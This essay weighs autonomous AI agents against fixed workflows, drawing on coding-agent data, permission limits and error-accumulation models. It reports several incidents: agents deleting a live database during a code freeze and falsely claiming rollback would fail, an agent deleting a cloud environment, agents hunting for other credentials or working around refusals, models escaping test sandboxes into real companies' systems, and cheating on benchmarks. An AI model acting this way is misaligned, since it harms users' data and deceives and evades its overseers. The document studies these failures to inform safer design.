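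Vercel's old version was already an agent, and the new one gave the model more freedom. Gumloop and Parcha went further, since their earlier products had fixed steps. Gumloop credited better models, while Parcha, like Vercel, wanted to stop writing code for every variation.

All three examples support the claim that better models make some fixed steps obsolete, but whether a step becomes obsolete depends on its purpose. Vercel's tools helped the model understand the data, and they got in the way once it could do that without them. A better model may also break simple rules less often, such as Vivint's for satisfaction surveys and Larson's for severity, but a line of code never breaks them and takes almost no work to maintain.

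### What coding agents can do in late 2026

The most capable agents write software. In November 2026, the developer Blahunka timed agents overnight as they built 11 features for his iPhone note-taking app (*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, 2026). The work took 14.6 hours, or about 80 minutes per feature. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features.

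He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One session acted as manager and wrote no code. For each feature, the manager started a new agent, approved its plan and let it build. The agent had to add automated tests of the app's screens and record the feature working on a simulated phone. Two reviewers, one running Claude and the other an OpenAI model, then checked the change. The agent fixed the problems they found, and the manager merged the result. The model was working for 26% of the night. The rest of the time, the agents were running builds, tests and other commands, or sitting idle.

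Blahunka's agents decided how to write each feature, but he had set the order of planning, building, review and repair. His overnight run is good evidence that agents can work for hours without a person, and it also shows how much checking he thought they needed. He doesn't compare the result with what agents would have produced without those stages.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, although the highest-level planning remained a tiny part of agents' output. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

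Success rates rose as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from the company's November update, which estimates how often agents finish without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that better models may not explain all of the increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assign.

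An unaided success rate of 46% would be useless for handling refunds, but it may be far better than any workflow could manage in research code, where hardly any task follows steps that someone could have written down. An agent used this way still needs someone available to take over. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

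### Whether users now grant longer runs

People who use coding agents heavily have been letting them work longer on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works between a user's instruction and its next stop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, and the median hardly changed from about 45 seconds.

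The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that the models could already work more independently than people let them, and that trust and more ambitious projects explain part of the change. Usage by its own staff gives some support for this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

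New users let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them have stopped approving every action and instead watch for problems. Some of the difference may arise because people who had bad experiences with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

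OpenAI's data show that people are giving agents bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, the company's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6%, and notes that a model estimated the durations from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to share their data for training.

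These figures count requests, and a user who asks for eight hours of work may not get it. They also describe a small group. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, with 12 for users who knew the subject well and five for novices. So in ordinary use the model chooses most of its own steps, but a person usually sets the goal and gives the next instruction after a handful of actions.

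### Whether success in code carries over to office work

A coding agent can use automated tests to correct its work as it goes. There are no such tests for a letter to an unhappy customer, and it may take a year to find out that a sales forecast was wrong.

Such tests also supply the rewards in training, so models get the most practice at tasks that a program can grade. When an agent does work that has no automatic checks, it lacks that feedback during the run and may also have learned less that applies to the work. Forrester sees this pattern in the market and says autonomy has gone furthest in coding, research and operating computers, while flowcharts with some model calls still dominate in finance operations, supply chains and customer service. This is an analyst's judgement, not a measurement, but it matches the experience of Parcha's first customers and Salesforce's.

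Even so, use outside programming is growing quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Anthropic's sessions. People would be unlikely to keep using agents for reports and spreadsheets if the results were worthless, but neither company reports how often those documents are correct. Johnston and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's own offices, where every department now relies on Codex, are an unusually favourable setting.

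Anthropic's figures on success by occupation cover sessions that produced code. People in software jobs had a success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 34% of these sessions, compared with 29% for everyone else. A lawyer who has Claude write a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts therefore does nearly as well as an engineer. But the lawyer's script is still code, and she can check it by running it on a contract she has already read. The result shows that people without a programming background can use coding agents, but it is only weak evidence about whether an agent could be trusted to advise on the contracts.

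Research is a better test, since a research report has no single right answer. Anthropic used another model to grade its system's reports on accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality, which let it evaluate hundreds of them. Human testers still noticed, as the automated evaluations had not, that early agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search results over academic papers and specialists' blogs. Anthropic then fixed this with new instructions.

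Some office work could have checks like those for code. For example, the two sides of a ledger have to agree, and a program can confirm that they do. The work of Vercel's d0 is harder to check, even though it writes code. A database rejects a query with a syntax error, but a query that adds up the wrong column runs normally and returns a plausible number. An employee who asked d0 for last month's sales would have no easy way to tell that the number was wrong. Vercel attributes the agent's success to files that already defined every measure clearly, and warns that a company with messy data would "just get faster bad queries".

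## The case for autonomous agents inside fixed limits

If Vercel's d0 writes a bad query, an employee gets a wrong sales figure, but if an agent that can also change the database makes a similar mistake, the company may lose its sales records. Supporters of a middle view care more about this difference than about who picks the steps. They would let the model choose the steps in a task and have ordinary software limit what each step can read, change or send.

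A model may fail to follow an instruction such as "don't touch the live orders", but if its database account lacks permission to change orders, the database will reject the change whatever the model writes. One such rule also covers every way the agent might try to make the change. The developer still has to know what the agent must never do, but that is usually easier than listing everything it should do.

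### Damage without an attacker

Agents do a good deal of harm even when nobody is trying to trick them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 130 of them, the model did something other than what the user wanted. Prompt injection contributed to only 21. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. These reports come from people who complained in public and from security researchers, so they can't show how often agents cause damage. But they suggest that a defence aimed only at attackers would miss most of what users complain about.

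Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behaviour among the company's own agents. When an employee wrote "cancel my job", one agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager" because they try to help but take steps the user never agreed to.

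The best-known case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one regardless and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts on his blog.

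Replit's agent had permission to change the live database, and the freeze did not remove it. A separate database for development would have prevented the loss, as would a read-only connection to the live one during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and introduced separate development and live databases. According to NDTV, he also pointed out that users could already restore a backup with one click. The agent's false statement could have stopped Lemkin from doing so.

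In December 2025, an agent interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers running them. The change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

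Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It added that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem, and called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

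The two accounts differ on blame, but in both the access was too broad. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro, and a second reviewer might well have done so. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon's reply is a good argument for fixed limits, whether or not AI's involvement was a coincidence. An engineer with excessive permissions might hesitate before deleting a system that customers are using, but a developer can't count on an agent to hesitate.

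### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. No outsider had manipulated the models, but their task was to attack something, so the incidents are weaker evidence about agents that do ordinary work.

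OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found a fourth in August. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

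The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests involving one contractor, Irregular, and in each case the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. They look more like one repeated mistake than separate failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet and the model took unauthorised actions there.

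| Model's developer | How the model reached the internet | Limit that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | A connection left open by mistake | A network block that somebody had tested |
| Meta, one incident | A connection left open by mistake | A network block that somebody had tested |
| Google, three companies | A connection left open by mistake | A network block that somebody had tested |
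| OpenAI | An escape from an isolated environment | A stronger sandbox |
| Anthropic, in the UK institute's test | Access that the institute granted | A list of permitted addresses |

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems it could attack. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. In September, it partly withdrew that judgement after finding that the models were willing to do harm to complete the task and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

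Gemini and an unreleased Anthropic model stopped once they recognised that the companies were real, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company. When Anthropic simulated the situation Claude Mythos 5 had been in, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, but even the lower one is far too high for a developer to rely on the model to hold back.

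Nobody noticed at the time, either. Anthropic's runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, the earliest in January. The two affected organisations the company had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. Katie Moussouris, whose firm Luta Security helps companies manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the developers weren't monitoring their models in real time.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats all this as a containment problem, which security engineers have known how to handle for decades. That view fits the tests with an open connection. OpenAI's case is harder, because the models found a way out of an isolated environment.

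### What each limit fails to stop

The agent investigating why some of the online shop's purchases fail needs only read-only access. It can study the error log and the code without being able to alter either, and find the rounding mistake, which a person then fixes. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, however. An agent that can read a password and send text elsewhere can leak that password. Leaks of passwords, access keys and similar data made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified.

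A limit's effectiveness also depends on where the developer enforces it. A coding agent usually has built-in tools for reading and editing files, plus a shell, which runs almost any command the operating system accepts. In 77 of the reports, restrictions on the built-in tools did not apply to the shell, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tools could still delete it through the shell. Some products check each shell command against a list of forbidden patterns, but the list can miss deletions because there are many ways to delete a file, and a harmless-looking command may run a program that deletes one. A permission on the file itself applies whichever method the agent uses.

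In a sandbox, the shop's agent could work on a copy of the code and make test purchases that charge nobody. The copy and any password the developer puts in the sandbox would still be exposed. Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that some blocked ordinary tests and builds, and the product then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious, because every new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

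Under least privilege, the agent might get permission to change only the pricing code. It couldn't delete the shop's database, but it could still set every price to zero. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, described agents that did more than expected while staying within their permitted workspace. It is also hard to work out in advance which permissions an open-ended task needs, and it is tempting to give the agent an engineer's own permissions, as AWS reportedly did.

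Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible so that the agent can work freely. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can see what each command did and go back. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. Agents also completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, as many as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

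The recovery tests were few, and the researchers designed them, but the results are encouraging for work on files. Other actions are harder to undo. Nobody can unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, and a shop that restores last night's database loses today's orders. In the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harm was permanent. Some of that harm was avoidable, since it included personal files without backups and code not yet saved to version control. The user also has to review the changes properly before accepting them.

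A limit on steps, time or money ends loops such as Auto-GPT's repeated Google search. It does little to prevent sudden damage, because deleting a database can take a single step. A time limit of a few hours would have cut short Anthropic's test runs, but it would also interrupt the long coding jobs that people want autonomous agents for.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Human approval can cover cases that no one foresaw when writing the rules, provided that the program enforces the approval step. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her request for confirmation was only an instruction, whereas in Claude Code's manual mode the program itself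 waits for an answer before it runs a command.

The user then has to read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, which avoids the requests altogether.

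Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was using the result to justify fewer interruptions. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

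Yan found a similar weakness in people who saw far fewer requests. In this study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the review to a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

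The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and about 15 points less than the model. The 35 participants in this group set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them. They faced 245 unwanted actions in total, of which 148 (about 60%) went ahead, 133 of them with the participants' approval. About 40% got through when people decided on each action individually. Eighteen requests are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation for these approvals.

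*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's request may lie outside the requested action. Copying a customer list into a shared folder, for example, looks harmless unless the person remembers that the agent made that folder public an hour earlier. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent kept looking for another way to do the same job.

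Claude Code's newer default, auto mode, uses a second model to approve actions instead of asking the user. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In Anthropic's earlier and harder test, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

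This check is probably better than a user who approves everything, but it relies on another model's judgement, which can be wrong, whereas a database permission allows or blocks the same actions every time. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, objects that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they may have little control over. Developers can spare users much of this choice by using fixed permissions to block whatever the agent should never do, and asking a person only about rare and irreversible actions.

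### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

On May 1, 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, six government agencies published joint guidance on agents. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories:

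- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from an insecure setup, such as a system that checks permissions once at start-up and relies on the old answer from then on.
- **Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts in a way nobody intended. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
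- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. One agent may invent a fact, for instance, and others may then treat it as true.
- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents contribute to a decision and their scattered logs make it hard to find out which one caused an error.

The agencies illustrate these categories with invented scenarios and don't estimate how common each problem is. They recommend most of the limits above, including isolation, rollback and human approval of high-impact actions. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

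They advise organisations to start with "clearly defined low risk tasks" and widen an agent's access gradually, taking it back when something fails. They also say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. This advice is stricter than much of what developers already do with coding agents.

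The advice also fits poorly with the case for agents, because a fixed workflow handles clearly defined, repetitive tasks well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly acknowledge this by asking organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. A cautious organisation that followed the guidance might reasonably conclude that it didn't need an agent yet. But the agencies intend their caution to last until security practices and standards mature, and a well-defined first task lets an organisation learn how its agent fails with little at stake.

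### Where the three views part

Fixed limits can contain the damage from a mistake, but they don't make the agent's work correct. Supporters of workflows expect small errors to accumulate over a long run, while supporters of autonomy expect a capable model to notice and repair them. They also disagree about attacks that manipulate the agent, because it is unclear whether the agent would still be useful if its permissions were narrow enough to make such an attack harmless.

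They also disagree about whether the work that only an agent can finish is worth the risk of an unexpected bill. Finally, they disagree about whether developers who became dissatisfied with autonomous agents went back to workflows or kept the agents and restricted their access.

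## Do errors build up over a long task?

The best-known argument against autonomous agents is a multiplication. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the outcome of one step has no effect on the next, and a single mistake spoils the whole run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

P(run) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, an agent will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. Parcha used this calculation when it explained why it had given up agents. A developer who tests the steps separately and finds each one 95% reliable might think the agent is nearly ready, even though it would fail almost two-thirds of its twenty-step tasks.

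The same formula can support optimism. An agent's chance of finishing falls to one half after this many steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 13 steps without an error. At 99% it can do 69 steps with the same chance, and at 99.9% it can do 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent do a job ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The calculation is therefore a reason to doubt an agent only where its per-step success rate is too low for the job, and only if the calculation's assumptions hold.

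### What a check changes

A coding agent that runs tests after each change breaks one of those assumptions, because a mistake no longer has to spoil the run. Suppose a check catches a share c of the agent's errors, and the agent retries the step each time. Let s be the probability that the step ends up right. The agent succeeds at the first attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)c it makes an error, the check catches it, and the agent is back where it started, with the same chance s as before. So

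s = p + (1 − p)c × s

which rearranges to

s = p / (1 − (1 − p)c)

With p = 95% and c = 90%, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, and a twenty-step run succeeds 90% of the time instead of 36%. This takes about one extra attempt per run.

This result assumes that the agent can retry as often as it likes, that the check never rejects correct work, and that every retry has a fresh, independent chance of success. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. For a run of twenty steps at 95% each:

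| Arrangement | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| No check | 36% |
| Check catches 90% of errors, unlimited retries | 90% |
| The same, but only one retry per step | 86% |
| The same, but the check also rejects a tenth of correct work | 89% |
| The same, but half the errors recur on every retry | 57% |
| Check catches only 50% of errors, unlimited retries | 59% |

Limited retries and false alarms do little harm on their own, but recurring errors do a lot. If a model uses the wrong meaning for a database column, it will probably do so again on the next attempt, and then no number of retries helps. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effects, which is true of a failed software test but not of an email sent to the wrong customer.

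Whether errors build up in practice therefore depends mainly on how many the agent detects and whether a second attempt goes differently from the first.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how an agent's success changes with the length of the task. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. They are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses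 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would.

These horizons have grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies its values from METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Their 80% horizons were 49 minutes and 3.1 hours. In an update on November 20, METR reported that models were improving quickly and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. According to The Information's account of the update, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

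The exact time horizons are uncertain. Only five tasks in the 228-task suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because there are few long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

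Cheating makes the numbers even harder to interpret. METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. For the models in its spring risk report, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A test that an agent can cheat will also miss some of its errors during ordinary work, so the problem affects the correction formula as well as the benchmark.

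Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside the two companies to estimate the horizon at 80% success. He put it at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. These ratios are rough, because the METR-based estimates were extrapolated from the models' scores on a general capability index, and because real assignments may include some that nobody could finish. But even if the ratios were several times too large, a developer would be unwise to treat METR's 80% horizon as the length of task an agent can do unsupervised in an office.

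### The half-life model and its retraction

In May 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of why success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human time. If h is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

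S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the same multiplication, applied to minutes instead of steps. It makes h a half-life, meaning that the success rate halves with each additional h minutes of task length. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model METR had tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought the pattern suggested that agents were not very good at recovering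 from earlier mistakes.

The later measurements copied by Metavert fit less well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon the half-life model predicts | 80% horizon METR estimated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
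| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

Most of the intervals include the prediction, and all six models took the same tasks, so these aren't six independent tests. Still, every estimate is below the prediction. The agents fail more often on short tasks than they would if the risk were constant, and their success then declines more slowly as the tasks get longer.

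OpenAI's internal success rates also fall more slowly with task length than the squaring rule predicts. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents completed 35%. In March, the rule predicted 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, so they may hold back long ones that look hopeless, which would inflate the success rate for longer tasks.

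Ord has since changed his mind, concluding this year that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The hazard rate is the risk that an agent that hasn't yet failed will fail in the next moment, and Ord now thinks it declines as the task goes on. If he is right, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, and the multiplication underestimates how often agents complete long tasks.

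Zhao argues that METR's curve can't support this conclusion either, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 40% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks of every length are easy, its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 67.5%. Extrapolating from that average with a constant risk of failure would give 46% at two hours and 21% at four, but the true averages are 53% and 42%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. The agent seems to become more reliable during a task, although its risk of failure stays constant within each one. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao proves more generally that curves like METR's are compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or even rises during a task.

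There is also direct evidence that a task's length is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. If equal stretches of time carried equal risk, an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of half-hour ones, since 0.95¹⁵ is 0.46. Difficulty does rise with length above 30 minutes, but the cause need not be an accumulation of small errors.

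### Agents that fail the same way every time

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Distinguishing between these requires running each task repeatedly. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of those tasks, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of them.

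The pattern holds across models. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In another 2026 analysis of the same data, Merlet Echavarría found that for an agent to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row, a task has to be about 2.4 times shorter than one it has an even chance of completing once. With a constant risk of failure, four runs in a row would be like one run four times as long, so the task would have to be four times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than the half-life model predicts, even after accounting for some tasks being harder than others.

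This helps anyone who wants to automate one recurring task. A developer can run the agent on the task many times, and if the agent keeps succeeding, it will probably continue to do so while the task and the model stay the same. But retries become less useful, because a second attempt at the tasks GPT-5 never solved would have failed too. Recurring errors of this kind brought the twenty-step run down from 90% to 57%.

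Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI (2026) examine such failures more closely in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They had models act as customer support staff for a simulated online computer-parts shop, built by the company, on 150 tasks written by people with support experience. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Those models are a year old, so the rate is out of date, but the descriptions of what went wrong are still useful. The failures followed patterns and did not look random.

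In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word, so the search returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max had made all the right calls up to that point, but they treated the empty result as correct and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the empty result by searching for the product name instead. In another run, the same model made up a customer's email address, got an error, and recovered by searching with other details. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps would have counted that run as a failure once the model made up the address.

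GPT-5 failed in a different way when sorting support tickets. A parent wanted a refund for something a child had bought without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. The ticket belonged under returns because the customer already had the goods, but GPT-5 didn't move it there. It had retrieved every ticket correctly, and no tool returned an error that could have alerted it. It would have failed for the same reason in a much shorter task.

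Two more OpenAI estimates, reported by EconoTimes, suggest that the kind of work can matter as much as its length. Without human help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Someone deciding whether to hand over a job would learn more from these two figures than from the number of steps.

### Errors that stay in the context

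The correction formula assumes a caught error has no further effect. But in a real agent, the failed attempt usually stays in the context, and the model reads it again at every later step.

Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. They gave the models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan. The difficulty of reading a long context did not explain the whole effect, and larger models were just as prone to it. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the problem and allowed it to carry out much longer tasks in one go.

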